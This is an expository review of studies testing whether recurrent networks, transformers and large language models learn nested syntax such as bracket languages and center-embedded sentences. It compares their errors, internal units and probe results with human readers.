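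Several encouraging results concern only the length of strings. Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs with exactly the number of units given by their formula. On strings up to twice as long as any in training, the networks' average error in predicting the right closing bracket was below one in 10,000. For the larger languages, training had included only a small fraction of the possible combinations of open brackets, so the networks had not simply memorized each one. Yao and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 700 symbols, with eight bracket types and at most ten brackets open at once. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 1,400 symbols when position was given as a simple fraction, but not with two standard ways of marking position. Neither study tested nesting deeper than in training.

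In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) varied sentence length and nesting depth separately. Their artificial sentences nested invented nouns and verbs, and each verb had to agree with its noun in number. Filler words made some sentences longer without making them deeper. In the most deeply nested training set, each clause had a 0.5 chance of containing another, and they removed roughly the deepest 5% of sentences. By that rule, the training sentences had at most about five noun-verb pairs, or depth 4. The test sentences had up to ten pairs.

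The researchers trained six types of recurrent network, including two with an added stack. All six handled longer gaps between a noun and its verb than those in training, but none reliably handled deeper nesting. In more deeply nested sentences, the LSTMs typically got the first few verbs right, but only about as many as the training sentences had contained. These first verbs belong to the innermost clauses. One LSTM also did well on the last verb but failed on those in the middle.

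Limited memory capacity probably does not explain the failure. By Hewitt and colleagues' formula, an LSTM needs about 20 units to keep track of ten singular or plural nouns, and the network that Lakretz and colleagues examined most closely had at least 26. It had apparently learned a method that worked for familiar levels of nesting but not for new ones. One unusual part of this method was that a single unit stored the grammatical number of several nouns at once.

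### Networks with a built-in stack

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) found that only networks with a stack or a tape succeeded on context-free tasks. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks that require different kinds of memory, and tested them on longer strings than in training. Ordinary recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalize on tasks that require more than a finite-state machine, but LSTMs managed tasks that require counting. More training data did not help some of the networks without a stack or a tape, even though they could fit the training examples perfectly.

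One of the context-free tasks was to reverse a string. To do this with a stack, a device must store every symbol before it can produce the first one, so a longer string requires a deeper stack. The test therefore covered greater depth as well as greater length.

It is not clear why added stacks helped here but not with nested agreement. Delétang and colleagues reported the best of ten training runs, because they wanted to know whether a design could learn the right method at all. The tasks also differ in how much they depend on the stack. A network can keep five nouns in its ordinary hidden state, so it can learn to handle short nested sentences without using the stack properly. Reversing long strings is much harder without a stack.

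When a network has a built-in stack, its designers supply push and pop operations that work the same way at every depth, and the network only has to learn when to use them. Success with such a network indicates that training can find a general rule when the right kind of memory is already there, but it leaves open whether training can produce that memory in an ordinary network.

### What transformers learn

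Transformers can learn complicated grammars from examples. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained them on artificial context-free languages with sentences hundreds of symbols long. A short stretch of such a sentence could belong to several types of phrase, depending on the wider context. To find the structure, a conventional parser has to use dynamic programming, storing the possible analyses of short stretches and combining them into analyses of longer ones. Models like GPT, which predict each symbol from the earlier ones, learned the languages accurately and could generate new sentences in them. Models like BERT, which fill in missing symbols using the text on both sides, did less well on very deep nesting.

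Testing a network on new sentences from its training grammar does not show how it handles nesting deeper than that grammar usually produces. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) examined this using strings of brackets. Small four-layer transformers learned strings of depth 4 at every length tested, up to 256. When depth was unlimited, they succeeded only up to length 64, even though the training and test strings were the same length.

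In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on strings up to size 32 and tested them on strings up to size 256. They tried 27 combinations of network size and position marking, with five training runs for each. With unlimited depth and one type of bracket, a task that requires only counting, only one run succeeded at every string size. With two types, no run did. But the networks also failed to generalize to longer strings when the depth stayed within 4. Length alone can therefore cause failure, so the failures with unlimited depth don't clearly show that depth was the problem.

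Jerad and colleagues also found a gap between theory and training. Their fixed-depth transformers reached at most 83% accuracy on strings with two types of bracket, although suitable parameter settings exist in theory. Repeating layers and adding blank positions raised this to 87%. Theory predicts an advantage for repeated layers on true-or-false formulas in which each "and" or "or" comes after the parts it joins. On these formulas, accuracy rose from 67% to 75%.

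*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) separates length from depth by extending some strings at the same level of nesting and others by applying the recursive rule again. It concludes that depth is the greater problem for language models. In one arithmetic comparison, a model solved long, shallow expressions but not deeply nested ones with fewer terms. The distinction matters more for a transformer than for a recurrent network, because a transformer's memory grows with the text, so it has room to store the open brackets in a deeper string that is no longer than the ones it can handle. If it fails on such a string, the more likely explanation is that it never learned to treat every level alike.

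Without written reasoning, large language models did no better on the bracket test. Altabaa and colleagues tried five, and none could reliably handle the longest strings. With written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most of the other tasks but still failed on brackets. The researchers suspect this was due to the answer format, which required listing all the permitted next symbols at each position, so the failure is weak evidence that the model could not follow the nesting.

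The training data also affect which rule a network learns. In experiments from 2024, center-embedded training sentences pushed language models toward hierarchical rules and away from rules based on word order. The sentence "the cats the dog chases run" suggests why. If each verb agrees with the most recent noun, "chases" comes out right but "run" comes out wrong, while agreement with the first noun gets "run" right and "chases" wrong. To predict both verbs, a network has to keep the clauses apart, but at depth 1 it can do this with one rule for the inner verb and another for the outer verb.

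## Do recurrent networks fail on nested sentences as people do?

To compare recurrent networks with people, researchers give both the same sentences and check whether they have trouble with the same ones. Jeffrey Elman started this line of work in 1991 with a small recurrent network that learned to predict the next word in a simplified language. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the network could encode the structure of sentences with several relative clauses, one inside another.

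### Small networks without a separate memory

Elman's network had no stack, and neither did the later ones that reproduced patterns of human difficulty. Christiansen and Chater describe simulations, published by Christiansen and Maryellen MacDonald in 2009, that built on work from 1999. Each network learned one of two artificial languages. Both had possessives, clauses at the end of a sentence, and subject-verb agreement. One also had center-embedded clauses, and the other had crossed dependencies like those of Dutch. The researchers scored how well the networks' next-word predictions fitted the grammar.

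With one level of embedding, the nested and crossed patterns were equally hard for the networks. With two, the networks did better on the crossed pattern, in line with the experiment by Bach and colleagues on Dutch and German listeners. The networks produced this result without a special memory limit. The 1999 work had found that networks of this kind are biased toward links between nearby words even before training, so they need training on center-embedding to overcome that bias.

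The networks also gave doubly nested sentences better ratings when one verb was missing, an effect called the missing-verb illusion. Christiansen and MacDonald tested this on people, who read sentences one word at a time and then rated them. One experiment compared sentences of equal length, such as "The chef who the waiter who the busboy offended appreciated admired the musicians" and the same sentence with "frequently" in place of "appreciated". Like the networks, people gave the ungrammatical version with "frequently" better ratings.

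These matches suggest that the networks and people share some limitation, but not what that limitation is. A queue, for instance, would also make crossed dependencies easier than nested ones. Researchers have to examine a network's units to find out what it does with each noun.

### How one unit carries a subject's number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) examined an LSTM with 1,300 units in two layers. Other researchers had trained it on English Wikipedia text, with no special training in agreement. Lakretz's team gave it openings such as "the boys near the car" and checked whether it assigned "greet" a higher probability than "greets". The noun "car" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and its verb that can cause an agreement error.

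They then ablated each unit in turn by fixing its activity at zero, and repeated the test. Two units stood out. The table shows how often the network gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points.

| Opening | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
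| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Unit 776 is therefore essential for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones, at least when the attractor has the opposite number from the subject. Neither ablation mattered when the verb came right after its subject.

An LSTM unit can hold a value across several words because it has gates. Its content C changes with each word t as follows:

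C_t = f × C_{t−1} + i × N_t

N_t is the new value for the current word. The gate f controls how much old content the unit keeps, and the gate i controls how much new content it takes in. Both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit represents plural as +1 and singular as −1. Ideally, f is 0 and i is 1 at "boys", so the stored value C becomes +1. At "near the car", f is 1 and i is 0, so C stays at +1 even though N_t is −1 at "car". A third gate releases the stored value when the verb is due. The real units came close to this pattern.

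The network can do without these two units over short distances because other units also carry number, though only that of the latest noun. Lakretz and colleagues trained a simple program to read the subject's number from the rest of the network. The program was correct until the attractor appeared, and then it gave the attractor's number instead.

The long-range units work only if their gates open and close at the right words. The researchers looked for units whose activity reflected the number of open nodes, the measure that Nelson and colleagues compared with brain recordings. One such unit registered whether a phrase separated the main subject from its verb, and it had strong connections to the two long-range units. So the network's handling of subject-verb agreement depends partly on sentence structure, not only on the order of the nouns.

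Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the search in an Italian network of the same size. Ablating its most important unit lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects with singular attractors, and from 98% to 95% in the reverse case. They then trained 19 more networks with the same design. In all 20, ablating a single unit could clearly lower accuracy, though never to chance.

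They therefore also removed the most important units together. Italian adjectives agree with nouns in gender. Removing just three units lowered average accuracy on gender to 52% or 56%, depending on which noun was feminine. Number and gender relied on different units, whereas a stack of nouns would store each noun as one item with both features attached.

### Two subjects and one place to store them

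A long-range unit holds one value, so it can keep the number of only one subject. In a center-embedded sentence, two subjects wait for their verbs at the same time. One of the Italian test sentences begins "Il figlio che la ragazza accanto ai padri ama evita", or "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids". The girl loves the son, and the son avoids somebody. The circuit should process it as follows:

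1. At "son", the long-range unit stores "singular".
2. At "girl", the long-range unit is still in use, so only the short-range units register the girl's number.
3. At "fathers", the short-range units switch to "plural".
4. Before "loves", no unit reliably holds the girl's number. The long-range unit holds the son's, and the short-range units hold the fathers'.
5. Before "avoids", the long-range unit supplies the son's number, which is the right one.

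The network may still get "loves" right, but only because "the son" is also singular. If the sentence began with "the sons", both memories would hold "plural", and the network should wrongly predict "love".

The failure should occur only if both dependencies are open at once and another noun separates the inner subject from its verb. Lakretz and colleagues tested this with four sentence types. The table gives the network's performance on the second subject's verb when the two subjects differed in number. Both subjects in each example are singular because the examples only illustrate the sentence types.

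| Example | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The son says that the boy loves | Good | Almost no errors |
| The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | Good | Almost no errors |
| The son that the boy observes avoids | Uncertain | Many errors, but better than chance |
| The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | Poor | Worse than chance |

In the two sentences with "says", that verb frees the long-range unit before the second subject appears. Recordings confirmed this. The unit's activity returned to about zero at the first verb, then rose or fell again at the next subject. In the nested sentences, the unit kept the outer subject's number throughout, and the network did better than chance on the outer verb, even though that verb is always farther from its subject than the inner verb is from its own.

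The network usually got the verb for "girl" wrong because it made the verb agree with the outer subject. If it had only failed to retain whether "girl" was singular or plural, it would have been right about half the time.

### The same sentences with Italian speakers

Lakretz and colleagues next gave the four types of sentence to 61 psychology students in Milan, all native speakers of Italian. Each student read 540 sentences over two sessions, shown one word every half second. A third of the sentences were correct, a third had a verb that was wrongly singular or plural, and the rest were fillers, many with other kinds of mistake. The students pressed a key when they noticed a mistake and judged each sentence at its end. Each session began with 40 practice sentences, and after every sentence the screen showed whether the answer was right. The researchers measured how often the students missed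 a wrong verb.

People made few errors on the sentences with "says". In nested sentences, they missed more wrong verbs when the two subjects differed in number, and this effect was larger for the inner verb than for the outer one. Both results match the network's. But on the inner verb of the longest sentences, people did slightly better than chance, while the network did worse than chance. The evidence that people beat chance is modest (p = 0.028): if they were only guessing, they would do at least this well about 3% of the time. Adding "next to the fathers" increased the effect of mismatched subjects in the network, but did not reliably increase it in people.

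*Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) reanalyzed the answers of the 55 people who completed the experiment. The table shows how often they missed a wrong verb when they first encountered each kind of error after the practice sentences. All the sentences have the same form as the one about the girl next to the fathers.

| Outer subject | Inner subject | Attractor | Missed at inner verb | Missed at outer verb |
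|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | singular | 14.5% | 23.6% |
| singular | singular | plural | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| plural | plural | plural | 10.9% | 25.5% |
| plural | plural | singular | 20.0% | 34.5% |
| singular | plural | plural | 40.0% | 29.1% |
| singular | plural | singular | 27.3% | 25.5% |
| plural | singular | singular | 61.8% | 18.2% |
| plural | singular | plural | 53.7% | 34.5% |

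On average, people missed 20% of the wrong inner verbs when the two subjects had the same number and 46% when they differed. For the outer verb, they missed 29% and 27%, so a mismatch made little difference on these first encounters. Like the networks, people seem to keep track of the outer subject more reliably than the inner one when the two differ in number.

When the outer subject was plural and the inner one singular, people missed more than half of the wrong inner verbs. Their small advantage over chance in the full experiment may therefore have come from practice. Lampinen looked for improvement in the condition with two plural nouns around a singular inner subject, but each person saw that kind of error only five times, and the trend was inconclusive (p = 0.063). The network had no comparable practice on the task.

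"Chance" also means different things for people and the network. The network chose between two verb forms, so guessing gives 50%. People judged whether a sentence contained a mistake, and someone who answered "correct" 60% of the time without reading would miss 60% of the wrong verbs. Correcting for this bias requires comparing the misses with how often people rejected correct sentences of the same type. Lakretz and colleagues reported those rejections separately but did not use them to measure agreement errors, because rejecting a correct sentence cannot be traced to one of its two verbs. People may therefore not have been above chance on the hardest sentences, though they showed no sign of the network's consistent failure.

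### Other explanations for the shared errors

People and the network could make similar errors for different reasons. In Lewis and Vasishth's model of reading, a verb triggers a search for a noun with matching features. In "the sons that the girl next to the fathers love", the plural verb "love" would trigger a search for a plural subject. "Sons" fits, so the reader may accept the verb even though its subject is "girl". The model therefore explains why people make errors when the two subjects differ in number, and it does so without assuming a shortage of storage units.

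The two explanations differ in when the error occurs. The network errs before the verb, by predicting the wrong form, while a reader who searches memory errs after seeing the verb. Earlier reading experiments, which Lakretz and colleagues review, fit the memory-search explanation better. After an incorrect verb, people read on faster if a misleading plural noun had come before it. Misleading nouns had no such effect when the verb was correct. If people had predicted the wrong form, a correct verb should have slowed them down.

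Distance explains part of the pattern. The counting rule of dependency locality theory gives "loves" a difficulty score of 5 and "avoids" a score of 4 in the sentence about the girl next to the fathers. In "the son that the boy observes avoids", both verbs score 3. The theory predicts a harder inner verb only in the longer sentence, but people had more trouble with mismatched subjects at the inner verb in both. It also doesn't explain why it should matter whether the other subject is singular or plural.

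The resemblance between people and networks varies by language. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested an English LSTM on similar sentences. In the shorter nested sentences, it made more errors on the outer verb than on the inner one, the opposite of the Italian results. In the longer ones, it fell below chance on the inner verb whenever the inner subject differed in number from both other nouns. Networks therefore fail in both languages when the inner verb is far from its subject, but in shorter sentences they make more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one only in Italian.

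### Missing recursion or too little memory?

Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the Italian network does not process nested sentences recursively. Its errors alone would not prove this, because a recursive mechanism that could store only one noun would also fail when it had to store two. The circuit is better evidence, because the network uses one mechanism for the outer subject and another for the inner one, whereas a recursive mechanism would treat both the same way.

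The network was large enough to track both subjects. By Hewitt and colleagues' formula, an LSTM needs only four units to keep track of two subjects that are each singular or plural. This network had 1,300, though it also needed units for the rest of Italian. Training had not taught it to use spare units for a second distant subject.

One likely reason is that sentences with two long dependencies open at once are rare in ordinary text, so errors on them add little to a network's training loss. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because a similarly sparse mechanism emerged in a network trained on an artificial language with deeper nesting. Early transformers also fell below chance in one condition of the English test, even though they have direct access to every earlier word. Newer models do much better on difficult sentences in general. *Comparing human and language models sentence processing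 difficulties on complex structures* reports 93.7% accuracy for GPT-5 on several complex structures, excluding sentences that mislead readers about their structure partway through.

The human results do not show recursion either. Every nested sentence in the experiment had only one clause inside another, so people could have used separate methods for the inner and outer verbs, as the network did, with a somewhat better memory for the inner subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest this too. People may be able to handle two long dependencies but not three, while the network can handle only one. However, if people had a second memory slot as reliable as the first, they should have found the inner verb about as easy as the outer one. The high error rates suggest that any second slot often fails, or that the two subjects interfere with each other in a shared memory.

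In their review of human capacity limits, Lakretz and colleagues propose that the brain may also rely on a small number of specialized units. This could explain why the middle verb is the hardest in "the cat the dog the rat bit chased ran". A long-range unit could hold the number of "cat", and "rat" is right next to "bit", but nothing would reliably store the number of "dog". Dependency locality also predicts difficulty at the middle verb, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the brain has such units.

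Adding a second embedded clause to the Italian experiment would not be enough to test for recursion. At half a second per word, people were already close to guessing on some sentences with one embedded clause, so failure on sentences with two could just be due to limited memory.

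## Do large language models handle nested sentences better than people?

At two levels of nesting, the best large language models answer questions about a sentence correctly far more often than people who have read it once. A few years earlier, transformers still failed on some sentences with a single embedded clause. Results depend on the model's size, the wording of the test and whether the model can write out intermediate steps, so one model's failure is weak evidence that later models will fail too.

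### GPT-2 and three added words

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 on two types of English sentence. The shorter type had the form "The keys that the man holds are", and the longer type added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". As with the recurrent networks, they checked which form of each verb got the higher probability.

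On the shorter sentences, the largest model, GPT-2 XL, nearly always got both verbs right. The other three rarely got the inner verb wrong, and got the outer verb wrong at most 20% of the time. On the longer sentences, all four models did worse than chance on the inner verb in one condition, where a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns. After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they usually gave "hold" a higher probability than "holds". The models did better than chance on the outer verb, even though it is farther from its subject. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues published an extended version with eight transformers and found the same sharp drop.

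The transformers fell below chance only when a singular subject stood between two plural nouns. If they could keep track of only one distant subject, they should also have fallen below chance when a plural subject stood between two singular nouns, as the English recurrent network did. All the models generally made more errors on singular subjects than on plural ones. A preference for plural verbs, combined with interference from the two plural nouns, could therefore explain much of the transformers' failure without any shortage of memory.

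The title's "unlike humans" refers to the earlier experiment with Italian speakers, since Lakretz and colleagues tested nobody in English. Even in that experiment, people often made errors on the inner verb when they first encountered a singular subject between two plural nouns.

### Instructions, practice and examples

The Italian speakers had instructions, practice and feedback, while GPT-2 received only the opening words of each test sentence. Lampinen argued that this made the comparison unfair. He repeated the test with two versions of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, one with 7 billion parameters (adjustable settings) and one with 70 billion, and placed two or eight example sentences before each test sentence (Lappin, 2026, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*).

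With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex nested sentences. The larger model beat people on almost every type of nested sentence. Both models improved significantly with eight examples. Lampinen noted that two examples contain less information than the instructions people received.

Chinchilla is also larger than GPT-2 and was trained differently, so comparing the two studies does not show how much the examples helped. The improvement from two examples to eight is better evidence of their effect, because the model stayed the same. Examples in a prompt do not change a model's parameters, so Chinchilla must already have been able to use the information they supplied.

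However, if the examples have the same form as the test sentences, a model could learn the shortcut "the first verb agrees with the second noun" and apply it without working out the clauses. People could learn the same shortcut during practice. Preparing people and models in the same way makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how either would handle an unfamiliar nested sentence.

The results also depend on how researchers test the models. Wang found in *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models* that GPT-2 and Gemma 2, an open model by Google, gave different probabilities to grammatical and ungrammatical center-embedded sentences, but did not reproduce the clear judgments of English speakers. Jennifer Hu and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models treat center-embedded sentences as ungrammatical, as people do. A model may reject a sentence because it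 is rare and still correctly identify who did what in it, so researchers have turned to asking models what such sentences mean.

### Comprehension at two levels of nesting

In *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, Daniel Hardt (2025) asked models which noun performed which action in sentences with one to four levels of center-embedding. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) write in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* that OpenAI's GPT-4 kept its accuracy up to three or four levels. Amouyal and colleagues describe the models' performance in Hardt's study as almost perfect when the prompt contained examples.

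Amouyal and colleagues then gave people and 31 models the same questions about seven difficult types of sentence. One type had two levels of center-embedding, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", with the question "Who did the student like?" Their prompts also included worked examples, but none had the structures being tested, so the models could not copy a pattern from them. The table shows some results for the doubly nested sentences.

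| Reader | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 98% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 90% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters (Meta) | 88% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion parameters (Alibaba) | 79% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters (Meta) | 62% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions (Google) | 20% |

GPT-5 and o3 always write out some reasoning before they answer, and their scores come from the low-effort setting. The other models in the table answered directly, so the results for GPT-4.1 and the largest Llama model show that a transformer can answer most of these questions without writing out intermediate steps.

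The conditions were much harder for people than for the models. People saw each word for 0.4 seconds, followed by a blank screen for 0.1 seconds, and the question came after the sentence had gone. Anyone who took more than five seconds to answer got no credit. Each person had two practice items and then saw a single test sentence. The models had access to every word of the sentence while they answered. The scores of 98% for the models and 32% for people therefore show that the models were much better at using text under these conditions, but people might do much better if they could reread the sentence at their own pace.

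Researchers disagree about which conditions are fair in other comprehension tests. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) reexamines a claim that language models do worse than people on very simple statements. It concludes that the original comparison overestimated people and underestimated models.

The questions about doubly nested sentences also covered only the innermost clause. To answer "Who did the student like?", a reader needs to connect "liked" to the nearest noun outside its own clause, "the teacher", but does not need to know who called whom or who sat. A reader could therefore score 98% and still have trouble with the middle verb, where people do worst in other experiments.

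GPT-5 (2025) is the newest model in these comparisons with people. Stronger models have appeared since, so its errors do not show the limits of current models. *HypotaxBench* (2026) instead uses a program to measure how deeply nested a sentence each of 27 models can write. A model can also add depth by putting clauses at the end of a sentence, so a high score would not show that it can handle center-embedding.

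### Parsing or guessing from meaning

A reader who knows that spiders catch flies can answer some questions about a nested sentence without working out its structure. Madhusudan and colleagues built a test called CenterBench to measure how much models rely on such knowledge. It has 9,720 questions about 360 center-embedded sentences, with 30 plausible and 30 implausible sentences at each depth from 1 to 6. The researchers made the implausible sentences by giving each noun a verb that suits a different noun, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted".

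Every sentence comes with six questions about each noun. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the easy questions are like "What did the dog do?" and "Who startled the dog?" Medium questions ask how many people, animals or things are in the sentence, or refer to one of them indirectly, as in "What did the entity that was startled do?" Hard questions are about causes and consequences. Unlike the questions in Amouyal's study, the questions here cover every verb.

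Madhusudan and colleagues first tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all without written reasoning. Across all question types, accuracy fell from about 80% at depth 1 to between 24% and 52% at depth 6. The models did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences at depths 1 and 2, but from depth 3 they did better on plausible ones, with the average gap reaching just over 9 percentage points at depth 6.

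The gap is much larger than average on the easy questions, which test most directly whether a model can identify who did what. The table shows Claude's scores on those questions with and without written reasoning.

| Depth | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, reasoning | Implausible, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
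| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without reasoning, Claude's accuracy fell by more than half on implausible sentences between depths 1 and 6, but by less than a fifth on plausible ones. A model that relied only on structure would not show this difference, so Claude evidently used knowledge of what usually happens where its analysis of the structure failed. It still made some use of structure, because 43% is well above what random guessing among seven nouns or verbs would produce.

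The pattern across question types supports this explanation. Together, the three models correctly answered 78.8% of "What did X do?" questions about plausible sentences and 51.2% about implausible ones. For indirect questions such as the one about "the entity that was startled", the gap was only 1.8 points. On questions about the consequences of someone's involvement, the models did slightly better with implausible sentences, answering 20.4% correctly compared with 14.8% for plausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations led the models away from the events described in the sentence.

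Part of the gap may have another cause. The plausible and implausible sentences have the same pattern of clauses, but they differ in more than plausibility. At depth 2, one plausible sentence is "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over", and an implausible one is "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied". The second has prepositions attached to two of its verbs, so a reader also has to decide where one verb ends and the next begins. A fairer comparison would keep the same nouns and verbs and only rearrange them. Madhusudan and colleagues considered making the same animals do implausible things, but concluded they could not find enough suitable verbs for long sentences.

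The hard questions also have flaws unrelated to nesting. Claude answered only 44.5% of them correctly for plausible sentences at depth 1. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", one such question is what the consequence of the dog's involvement was, and the expected answer is "none". A reader could reasonably answer that the dog barked. The fall in accuracy on the easy questions is therefore stronger evidence about parsing than the overall scores are.

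People also rely more on meaning when a task is demanding, so a plausibility gap does not by itself distinguish them from models. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tested this by placing sums between the words of sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". In one condition, models had to solve the sums before answering a question about the sentence, while in another they could ignore the sums.

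OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini lost more accuracy on implausible sentences when they had to solve the sums, though o3-mini and o4-mini still got nearly everything right. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, lost about as much when they could ignore the sums as when they had to solve them, so the presence of the sums was enough to cause the loss. In a small human experiment, participants scored 2.5 points higher on plausible sentences than on implausible ones without sums, 3.5 points higher with sums to ignore and 6.4 points higher with sums to solve. Only 14 of the 33 participants met the criteria for inclusion, and the researchers did no statistical tests on their answers. None of these sentences was center-embedded, so the effect in CenterBench may not be specific to nesting.

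CenterBench provides little evidence about people because its human pilot had only 24 participants, three for each of eight sentences. On plausible sentences, they got 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% of answers right at depths 1 to 4. Claude without reasoning scored about 80%, 70%, 61% and 58% at those depths, averaged over the three groups of questions. But each human score comes from one sentence and 18 answers, so a single awkward sentence could explain why people did worse at depth 3 than at depth 4. The pilot is also too small to support the paper's conclusion that plausibility affects people less consistently than models.

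### What written reasoning changes

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out its reasoning, it answered more than 90% of the easy questions correctly at every depth, and plausibility made little difference. At depth 6, the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences shrank from 37.9 points to 2.7. Reasoning also helped Gemini and DeepSeek, but their gains were larger on plausible sentences, so writing out the reasoning does not always make a model rely less on meaning.

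GPT-5.1 Instant failed on deeply nested arithmetic in *Unraveling Syntax*. GPT-5.1 Thinking solved all the expressions, including those with seven levels of nesting, taking three to four minutes for each. This fits the mathematical results on written steps. The reasoning version may be able to apply a general procedure that the faster version cannot complete in a single pass.

More reasoning does not help every model. In the experiment by Amouyal and colleagues, more reasoning raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on doubly nested sentences by 61 points, but lowered that of the smallest Qwen model by 27. GPT-5 and o3 did not improve with higher reasoning effort because their accuracy was already nearly perfect.

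Madhusudan and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and found several kinds of mistake. In one sentence, Gemini chose "cycled around" as the bicycle's action because it made sense, although the correct verb was "orbited". In another, it worked out an odd relationship but rejected it as the answer. DeepSeek and Claude both counted the nouns in one sentence correctly and then abandoned the answer. On medium questions about implausible sentences at depth 1, reasoning lowered Claude's accuracy from 95.0% to 82.5%. Written reasoning may not reveal everything that leads to an answer, but these examples show that models can fail on a nested sentence after finding its structure.

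Written reasoning also helps models describe sentence structure. The 2025 version of *Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023) tested four models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1, on 30 new sentences that contained recursion. The models had to name the type of recursion, draw a tree of each sentence and add another level of the same type. Three linguistics graduate students graded each answer, and the majority decided the score. On the trees, o1 scored 0.87, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 scored about 0.36.

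One of the sentences was "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented", which has two levels of center-embedding. o1 drew its structure correctly, then added a third level to produce "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented". In this version, Nietzsche admired the philosopher, the philosopher wrote the prose and the prose expressed the worldview. Three levels of center-embedding are very rare in ordinary text, so o1 is unlikely to have copied this sentence.

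The overall score also covers easier types of recursion, such as rows of adjectives and possessives, so 0.87 is not o1's accuracy on center-embedding. The task also requires knowledge of linguistics, which o1 could have learned from textbooks. Most people who understand a sentence cannot draw its tree. The result shows that o1 could apply a recursive description to new sentences, but not that it uses that description when it processes text.

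### Looking for syntax inside models

Researchers use probes to find out how a model represents a sentence as it processes it. A probe is a simple program that learns to recover information from a network's internal activity. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced a syntax probe based on trees in which words link directly to each other. In "The cat that the fox chases moves", one link joins "cat" to "moves". The path from "fox" to "moves" has three links, because it passes through "chases" and "cat".

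The probe looks for a way to transform the model's activity so that distances between words match the number of links between them:

distance between words i and j = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

h_i and h_j are the model's lists of numbers for the two words, and B is a table of numbers adjusted during training. The double bars mean the length of the resulting list, treated as an arrow in space. After training, a standard procedure joins all the words of a new sentence by the shortest available connections. Researchers then check how many of those connections match the links in the correct tree.

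In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) applied this probe and a more detailed one to the language models Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. On ordinary English text, both probes recovered links far more accurately than the same procedure applied to the models' raw activity. Accuracy depended little on whether a word was predictable, so the models contain information about syntax that does not simply reflect how expected each word is.

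The probes were less accurate when linked words were farther apart or deeper in the tree. At a depth of 10 links in ordinary text, they did no better than the raw activity. The noun next to the verb also caused errors in simple sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves".

The test with center-embedded sentences is more relevant to recursion. Diego-Simón and colleagues compared sentences with one, two and three levels of center-embedding, and checked only the link between the innermost subject and its verb, such as "fox" and "protects" in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". Accuracy fell sharply as the nesting deepened. The distance between the two words cannot explain the drop, because they are next to each other at every depth.

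If a model treated every level of nesting alike, the link between "fox" and "protects" should look much the same however many clauses surround it. The result is therefore some evidence against a truly recursive mechanism in these models, but not strong evidence, because the probes learned from ordinary web text, in which deep center-embedding is rare. They may have failed to detect a link that the model represented in a slightly different form. For the center-embedded sentences, the raw activity worked as well as the trained probes, which also suggests that the probes had learned little that was useful for such sentences.

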